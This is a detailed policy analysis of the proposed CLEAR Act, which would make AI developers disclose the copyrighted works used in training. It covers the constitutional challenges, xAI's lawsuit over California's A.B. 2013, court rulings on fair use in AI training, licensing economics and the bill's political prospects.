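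A list of titles looks like such a disclosure. It concerns the developer's own product, and whether a dataset contains a particular novel is a question of fact, even if AI and copyright are hotly debated. A federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a phrase about minerals from the war in Congo, partly because the phrase carried a moral judgment. The CLEAR Act has "Ethical" in its name but doesn't require developers to make a statement like that. The Register should still avoid loaded labels such as "pirated".

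The burden is a bigger problem, because Ohio required only one more sentence in an advertisement in *Zauderer*, whereas a developer may have to match billions of documents to registration records. The purpose also differs, since a notice informs copyright owners rather than correcting a misleading advertisement. Some appeals courts apply *Zauderer* to disclosures with other purposes, such as labels showing where meat comes from, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether it covers them.

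If *Zauderer* doesn't apply, a court could use the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Requiring a notice from a company that sells its model should probably pass the lenient *Zauderer* test and has a reasonable chance under the intermediate one. The bill is more vulnerable when applied to a student or library that gives a model away. Both tests are for commercial speech, and the bill expressly covers noncommercial releases, so a court might apply strict scrutiny to the requirement for those filers.

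### xAI's suit against California

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It called A.B. 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). As a precaution, it also posted a brief disclosure that it says reveals no secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

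Besides the takings claim, xAI argued that the law compels speech and favors some viewpoints, because it exempts models used for security, aircraft and national defense, and because legislators hoped the summaries would help identify bias. It said consumers learn more from tests of a model's performance than from descriptions of its data. It also called the law unconstitutionally vague, because a "high-level summary" could be 100 words or 100 pages.

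Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The takings claim failed because the company had not identified particular secrets it would lose.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) gives Bernal's reasoning on speech at length. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, for instance by showing whether a developer used certain medical data. He was inclined to think the summaries fit *Zauderer*'s description, but applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under that test, he found "a distinct possibility",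 but not a likelihood, that xAI would win. Evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that California demands more than it needs.

Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for now. The statute follows "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics, and xAI used "dataset," a word it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 17 March, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), and Bernal paused his case. Its opening brief called his decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered in July that the summaries are factual product disclosures, which help people compare systems and judge their possible biases, and that xAI still hadn't named a specific secret it would have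 to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarizes both briefs.

The legal test the court applies could matter more than the result. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters want a more lenient test, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for one of the groups supporting the state, warned that repeated requests for injunctions could make AI transparency laws stop and start unpredictably. In its brief for a relaxed standard, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

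The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November, and none had surfaced by early December. A.B. 2013 remains in force. Only the temporary injunction is at issue, so the case could continue for years whichever side wins the appeal.

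### What would carry over to the CLEAR Act

The additional detail would help a developer challenge the CLEAR Act on trade secret grounds. xAI struggled to name a secret that a general summary would reveal, but the developer with 3,000 engineering manuals could point to their titles. Unlike xAI, though, the developer would be challenging a federal law, and an injunction would be harder to get because there is an established way to seek compensation from the United States.

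xAI's complaint about favored viewpoints would mostly disappear, because the CLEAR Act has no exemptions for particular uses and doesn't aim to detect bias. Its argument that ordinary people can't use the information would be weaker too. A songwriter needs no technical training to find her own song on a list.

But Bernal classified the summaries as commercial speech because they inform customers, while the CLEAR Act's notices are mainly for copyright owners. The Ninth Circuit has allowed disclosures to parties in "actual or potential" transactions, and those parties could include an owner who might sell a license. A developer that considers training fair use would answer that it needs no license, so there is no transaction to inform the owner about.

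Under the intermediate test, the developer could also point to the TRAIN Act's confidential subpoenas as a less extensive alternative. The government could respond that subpoenas don't help an owner who has never heard of the developer. That is a good response when the developer is small, but a weaker one when it is OpenAI or Google.

The CLEAR Act's phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" is no clearer than California's, and the bill doesn't list the topics a summary must cover. The Register's rules could resolve this vagueness, but some notices for new models would be due before the rules existed. Developers who had to file those notices would have a stronger vagueness claim than xAI's.

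### What trade groups and creators have argued

No first-hand statement on the CLEAR Act has surfaced from any technology trade group or from Re:Create, a coalition of library, technology and civil liberties groups. AI CERTs' *Senate Pushes CLEAR Act Transparency Forward* (2026) reports that Re:Create objects to the bill on trade secret grounds and claims it would erode fair use, but the article quotes no statement. It is a poor source because it carries a warning that AI may have written some of its content, and it wrongly reports that the bill uses the phrase "CLEAR Act Transparency" 27 times, when the phrase never appears in the bill.

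The closest direct statement on trade secrets is about a California bill, A.B. 412. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, said the bill would force companies to disclose proprietary information, "jeopardizing trade secrets" and helping "bad-faith actors" use the law against them. It did not say which secrets would be exposed. At the time, A.B. 412 would have imposed a duty similar to the CLEAR Act's, so the objection would apply to the CLEAR Act almost unchanged.

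Supporters of the CLEAR Act have focused on consent and copying. In a statement released by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), Elizabeth Matthews, head of the songwriters' society ASCAP, said AI laws must at least "protect human creativity and support accountable consent". She did not mention secrecy or free speech.

CAIDP, a policy group that supports California in the xAI case, replies more directly that xAI is claiming as its own secret the copyrighted material and personal data it obtained from other people. This is only partly right. A developer doesn't own a novel because it trained a model on it, but its choice of that novel can still be a secret, just as a restaurant can keep a recipe secret after buying all the ingredients.

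## Whether disclosure would get creators paid, and what it assumes about fair use

The CLEAR Act would not require developers to pay anyone, but its supporters expect payment to follow once owners know which works a developer used. Their argument has four steps:

1. Copyright owners have rights that some AI training violates.
2. They can't enforce those rights unless they know who used their work.
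3. The developer knows what it used, or can find out more cheaply than anyone else.
4. Owners who know can demand a license or sue, so developers will pay.

The Office of Senator Adam Schiff released statements from the CLEAR Act's endorsers. The president of the Writers Guild of America West said thousands of writers' work had been stolen for training. IATSE, the union for film and stage crews, said transparency would let its members enforce their rights. The AI developer Bria praised the bill for putting the burden on developers. The Authors Guild said authors could find out when a developer had used their work and "demand a license".

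### What courts have decided about training

Courts have given the claim that training violates owners' rights only partial support.

| Case | What the developer copied | Ruling on fair use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | 2,243 summaries of legal points, for a legal research tool | Not fair use (February 2025) | Affirmed on appeal, September 2026 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Bought and pirated books, for Claude | Training was fair use, but keeping a pirated library was not (June 2025) | Settled |
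| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Pirated books, for Llama | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market (June 2025) | Trial scheduled on other issues as of July 2026 |
| OpenAI cases in New York | Books and news articles, for ChatGPT | None yet | Motions pending |

*Ross* is the owners' clearest win. The ABA Journal reported that the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had changed his mind before ruling for Thomson Reuters. According to Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), he gave great weight to harm to a market for legal training data. The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026, holding that copyright protects the summaries and that copying them was not fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect words when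 there are very few ways to express an idea.

The case may matter little for chatbots, because the Third Circuit stressed that Ross's tool generated no new expression. But copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both found training highly transformative, meaning that the developer used the books for a new purpose. They disagreed about harm to the market, the fourth fair use factor. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup considered whether Claude's output would displace demand for the authors' books. The *Kadrey* judge thought that competition from new, noninfringing books could also count, which lawyers call market dilution. For example, if a model trained on romance novels fills online stores with cheap romances, human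 novelists lose sales even though no machine-written book copies theirs.

The *Kadrey* judge suggested that dilution might decide other cases, but the authors in this one had offered little evidence of it. The law professor Contreras (2026) summarizes the judge's position as saying that training on copyrighted works is usually not fair use, and that Meta won because the authors' lawyers argued the case poorly. The Copyright Office also accepts the dilution theory, and it concluded in a 2025 report that some training will be fair use and some will not.

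By early December 2026, no appeals court had ruled on training a generative model. The *Bartz* settlement ended that case before an appeals court could review Alsup's decision. The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those by the New York Times and the Authors Guild. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that he allowed 56 outside briefs on 6 November.

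Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the suing publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If every work qualified for the ordinary minimum of $750 in statutory damages, OpenAI and Microsoft could owe $8.1 billion.

Groups' positions on the CLEAR Act largely match their positions on fair use. The Recording Industry Association of America, the National Music Publishers' Association, SAG-AFTRA and both Writers Guilds endorsed the bill and filed briefs against OpenAI. The Association of Research Libraries opposed the bill and joined a brief supporting OpenAI.

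The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. If he agrees, the CLEAR Act would target the wrong activity. Its notices would list works that developers had lawfully trained on, but probably not the documents a chatbot looks up to answer a question.

### The Justice Department's brief

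The Justice Department filed a statement in the OpenAI litigation on 1 September, which The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces. The department argued that courts must judge training and output as separate uses. A newspaper publishes an article to inform readers, while a developer copies it to teach a model patterns in language. The department reasoned that training can't replace the article in the market because it shows nothing to the public. If a chatbot later reproduces the article, a court can judge that output separately.

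The department called the *Kadrey* court's treatment of market harm "deeply flawed". It gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department argued that, under the judge's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway for everything she published later. The comparison leaves out the judge's concern about scale, because one novelist who has learned from Hemingway can't flood the market with competing books.

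Stein doesn't have to follow the brief. Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI* points out that the brief's analysis does not depend on how the developer got the works, so the brief leaves open whether that affects fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told Stein that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use.

None of the rulings that the Congressional Research Service summarized in November held that training a generative model was itself infringement, so supporters of the bill are relying partly on a prediction about pending cases. Their argument is stronger when a developer has kept pirated copies, although a notice might not show where a copy came from.

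### Whether owners need a notice to sue

Copyright owners have filed more than 150 suits without any disclosure law, and EFF has described the existing suits as a "tidal wave". Many of the owners had other evidence. Disney and Universal could see their characters in pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs could point to Meta's 2023 paper on Llama, which named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source of training data.

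These cases show that some owners can sue without a notice, but they provide little evidence about owners whose work isn't recognizable in a model's output. A model may learn from a photographer's pictures of kitchen tiles without ever producing an image she would recognize as hers. She also can't assume that developers will name their datasets, since Meta's paper on its next model, Llama 2, described the data only in general terms.

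In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, EFF's account of its brief in the OpenAI cases, McSherry and Noble (2026) warn against seeing the suits as a fight between authors and giant companies. They argue that the outcome affects billions of people who aren't parties to the suits, including researchers and people with disabilities. That is a good reason for courts to protect fair use, but it doesn't help a photographer find out whether anyone copied her pictures.

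A notice could help individuals most through class actions, in which a few owners sue on behalf of many. A list with registration numbers would remove much of the difficulty that kept Books3 out of the *Bartz* class, and an author could then receive money without searching the database herself. Developers therefore have much more to fear from the list than from letters from individual authors.

### Who can find out most cheaply

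Global Music Rights, which licenses songs for performance, said the bill "properly puts the onus" on AI companies and promotes commercial efficiency. This is right about identifying the files used in training, because the developer already has them and it would be wasteful for 10,000 songwriters to investigate what one company could look up.

It is less clear that the developer can list registered works most cheaply, because developers often don't know who owns a file. A songwriter knows her own songs, so having the developer search for them at her request, as in the TRAIN Act and California's A.B. 412, may cost less when she knows which developer to ask.

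### What licensing deals show

Developers pay some copyright owners. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025, it reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Other offers are much smaller. In 2024, HarperCollins asked some authors to accept $2,500 a book for a three-year training license.

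Some deals followed lawsuits. PYMNTS reported that Warner Music settled with the music generators Suno and Udio and planned joint platforms with them. The same article says Disney agreed in December 2025 to license characters to OpenAI for its video generator, Sora. The $1 billion in that agreement was Disney's investment in OpenAI, so it is not evidence of what developers will pay for content.

None of these deals resulted from a disclosure law. A publisher of News Corp's size can assume that developers want its archive, and developers know whom to contact there. Copyright owners without a licensing department would learn the most from a notice, but almost none of the large reported payments went directly to such owners.

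Developers have two main reasons to buy a license, and a notice would affect only one of them. The first is to get access to the work. A newspaper can sell access to its paywalled archive or a live feed even if training is fair use, as the Justice Department acknowledged. A photographer whose pictures are already free to view online has no access to sell, and a notice wouldn't change that.

The second reason is to avoid being sued. According to ARL, Perlmutter, the Register, suggested in May that uncertainty about fair use was encouraging owners and developers to make deals. Disclosure would add to this pressure by revealing developers' legal exposure, but most of that pressure would disappear if the courts held that training is fair use.

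While the law is uncertain, the pressure on a developer to pay depends on how many works an owner has. If there is a 20% chance that the courts reject the developer's fair use defense, and the owner would then get $750 per work, the owner's expected award is $150 times the number of works.

| Who is claiming | Registered works | Expected award |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist | 1 | $150 |
| A publisher | 10,000 | $1.5 million |
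| A class as large as the one in *Bartz* | 482,460 | About $72 million |

The novelist's expected award is less than the $405 fee for filing a federal lawsuit. A court could award far more than the minimum, but her lawyer would also cost far more than the filing fee. The Copyright Office's small-claims tribunal is cheaper, but the developer could refuse to take part. A notice would therefore do little to strengthen her bargaining position unless she joined a class action or an organization that negotiated for many authors.

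### Whether disclosure has ever led to licenses

The claim that disclosure leads to licenses hasn't been well tested, because no government has yet made developers publish a list of works. The summaries required by European and Californian law are too vague for most copyright owners to use, and no license is known to have resulted from one. Both laws are recent, so this is only weak evidence against the claim.

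The nearest examples had different outcomes. Meta's paper led to a lawsuit that Meta won on fair use, so disclosure brought the authors who sued no license. In *Bartz*, a list of works led to payments, but the list came out of a lawsuit, and Anthropic was settling claims over pirated copies rather than buying a license for future training.

SESAC, which licenses music, said the bill "incentivizes developers to get consent before using" a work, since they would know that the owner could find out. That could happen with a valuable catalog. But a developer could also drop registered works and train on unregistered ones, which it wouldn't have to report. Getting a license wouldn't reduce its paperwork either, because the bill requires notices for licensed works too.

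Notices would be more reliably useful to owners who have already sold a license. A publisher might allow a developer to train one model on its books and later find the same books in the notice for another model. It could then check whether the contract permitted the second use. The Copyright Alliance said records could help both sides resolve several questions, including whether a developer had complied with licensing terms. This benefit doesn't depend on whether unlicensed training is fair use.

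### Who would receive the money

Large companies might gain most if licensing became normal. Hogg and Garcia (2026), in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, predict that rules treating training as theft would favor media companies with large catalogs and technology companies that can afford to negotiate, and would push aside small publishers, startups and working artists. The Justice Department made a similar argument, adding that license fees would act largely as subsidies for old media companies.

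The same concern applies less strongly to disclosure, which doesn't itself require developers to get a license. Hogg and Garcia themselves recommend "scalable transparency" for people concerned about consent and payment. They don't say whether the CLEAR Act would qualify, and the Act's requirement to match every file to registration records seems hard to scale.

Small owners would be in a stronger position if they could bargain together, as songwriters already do through collecting societies. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. This argument is persuasive for a copy of the whole web, where most owners are unknown, but much less so for registered songs and books. The Copyright Office thinks voluntary licensing is sometimes feasible, either individually or through collecting societies. In 2025,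 it recommended letting the market develop without government intervention for now.

### The separate aim of public trust

Some endorsers want disclosure for reasons unrelated to payment. The scientific publishers' association STM said the usefulness of AI tools in research depends on accuracy, replicability and auditability. The Copyright Clearance Center said disclosure would help produce reliable AI, and Bria said the public deserves to know what goes into the systems shaping daily life. These reasons would still apply even if courts held that all training was lawful.

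A list of registered works would be of little use to doctors and scientists. A doctor assessing a medical chatbot would want to know whether its data included withdrawn studies, unreviewed articles or patient forums. The notice might name a registered textbook but would omit unregistered papers, unregistered web pages and government reports that have no copyright. Another scientist also could not repeat the training from a list of titles. For these purposes, general information about all the sources, as the European template requires, is more useful than a complete list of the registered works.

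### Whether the bill burdens lawful training

The CLEAR Act does not mention fair use. A developer must file a notice with the Copyright Office even if a court has already held that its training was lawful, and could be penalized if it doesn't. Critics who quote a novel and companies that copy it to build a search engine don't have to notify the Office.

Klosek and McColgan reported that Re:Create, a coalition to which ARL belongs, had opposed the bill in a statement saying it "would erase the fair use right." Re:Create (2025) had earlier argued that requiring licenses for all training would amount to a massive tax on AI research and leave the technology to a few dominant companies. That argument does not apply directly to the CLEAR Act, which requires a report, not a license.

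Supporters usually reply that the bill requires developers to report the works they use, not to ask permission. A developer could still train on a novel over the author's objection, list it in the notice and defend the training as fair use, as it can today. The supporters are right on this point, and "erase" is an exaggeration.

But their reply is incomplete, because the enforcement clause would let a court order a developer that hadn't filed a notice to stop using a work, even if the use was fair. Fair use would then not protect the developer's use until it filed. Congress could avoid this by keeping the financial penalty for missing notices but letting courts order a developer to stop using a work only after finding infringement. Copyright owners would lose their strongest means of forcing a developer to file, so courts would need the power to order the filing.

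The cost of reporting is a more serious objection than the legal effect. Suppose a startup wants to train a model on engineering manuals and is confident that this is fair use. Matching the manuals to registration records would cost it $20,000. Publishing the list would raise its chance of being sued from 1% to 5%, and defending a suit would cost $1 million even if it won. The added risk has an expected cost of $40,000, which brings the total cost of the notice to $60,000. If the manuals are worth less than that to its product, the startup will leave them out. If the owners offer a license and a promise not to sue in exchange for $30,000, it may pay them even though the law lets it use the manuals for free.

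Klosek and McColgan fear this kind of effect on libraries. Supporters can answer that the same exposure would deter unlawful training, since a notice would reveal lawful and unlawful training alike. Which effect matters more depends largely on how much training is unlawful, and the courts haven't decided that. Limiting the duty to widely used models would at least exempt most small developers.

Licenses bought out of caution could also change the law. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit held that an oil company's photocopying of journal articles was not fair use, partly because the company could have bought a license through the Copyright Clearance Center. The more licenses developers buy, the more easily copyright owners can argue that unlicensed training costs them real income. The Copyright Alliance has already told Stein, whose rulings the Second Circuit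 reviews, that "robust licensing markets" for AI training exist.

Sag answers that owners can't control the market for a transformative use, and that licenses sold to provide access or avoid litigation don't prove that a broader market exists. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* also declined to count lost training fees, because owners lose those fees only if the developer needed a license. If Stein rejects that reasoning, notices could gradually narrow fair use without Congress amending the statute.

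### The White House framework

The White House published recommendations for AI legislation in March 2026. It said it believed training on copyrighted material is lawful, but it acknowledged arguments to the contrary and supported letting the courts decide. It advised that "Congress should not take any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the question, as Giella quotes it.

On a narrow reading, a disclosure law would not conflict with this advice. Judges would apply the same four factors and could still decide either way. A notice would give them information they can already order a developer to produce in a lawsuit. Perlmutter saw no tension between disclosure and this advice. She told senators that it was important for owners to know about training and that changing the fair use statute might be premature. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which has long wanted a transparency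 law, welcomed the recommendation to leave fair use to judges.

On a broader reading, almost any disclosure law would affect fair use, because notices would lead to more lawsuits, give owners better evidence and perhaps encourage the licenses that owners cite as proof of a market. The narrow reading is more sensible, because a court can better apply a test that depends on the facts when it knows what a developer copied. Congress could support this reading by adding that a notice is not an admission of infringement and that nothing in the Act affects fair use, though owners could still use the notices to decide whom to sue.

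The White House also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, which generally stops competitors from agreeing on prices. According to the Justice Department, such a law should not address when a developer needs a license. The law would fit well with the CLEAR Act, whose notices would show small owners which developers to approach. But a developer that expected to win on fair use could still refuse to negotiate.

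### What this means for the bill's chances

The administration's position makes it harder for the bill to pass. In February, Klosek and McColgan wrote that the bill was unlikely to become law in this Congress and that the administration would almost certainly oppose legislation that burdens AI development. In its brief, the Justice Department treats rules that make AI significantly harder to develop as a threat to national security, which supports their prediction. But no White House statement on the CLEAR Act itself has surfaced, and the bill has at least one Republican supporter in Curtis.

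The dispute over state laws could help or hurt the bill. The White House also wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. If a federal law displaced California's A.B. 2013, creators' groups could demand a national disclosure duty in return. Developers might accept one to avoid different rules in each state. But if Congress overrode the state laws first without requiring disclosure, developers would have much less reason to agree to a national duty later.

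Klosek and McColgan expected copyright proposals to be absorbed into negotiations over higher-priority legislation. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a broad AI bill that includes copyright provisions, shows how that could happen. It would go further than the CLEAR Act by making developers liable for training on at least some copyrighted works, which would conflict directly with the White House's advice. A disclosure duty could be the compromise in negotiations over such a bill, because it would give creators something while leaving fair use to the courts.
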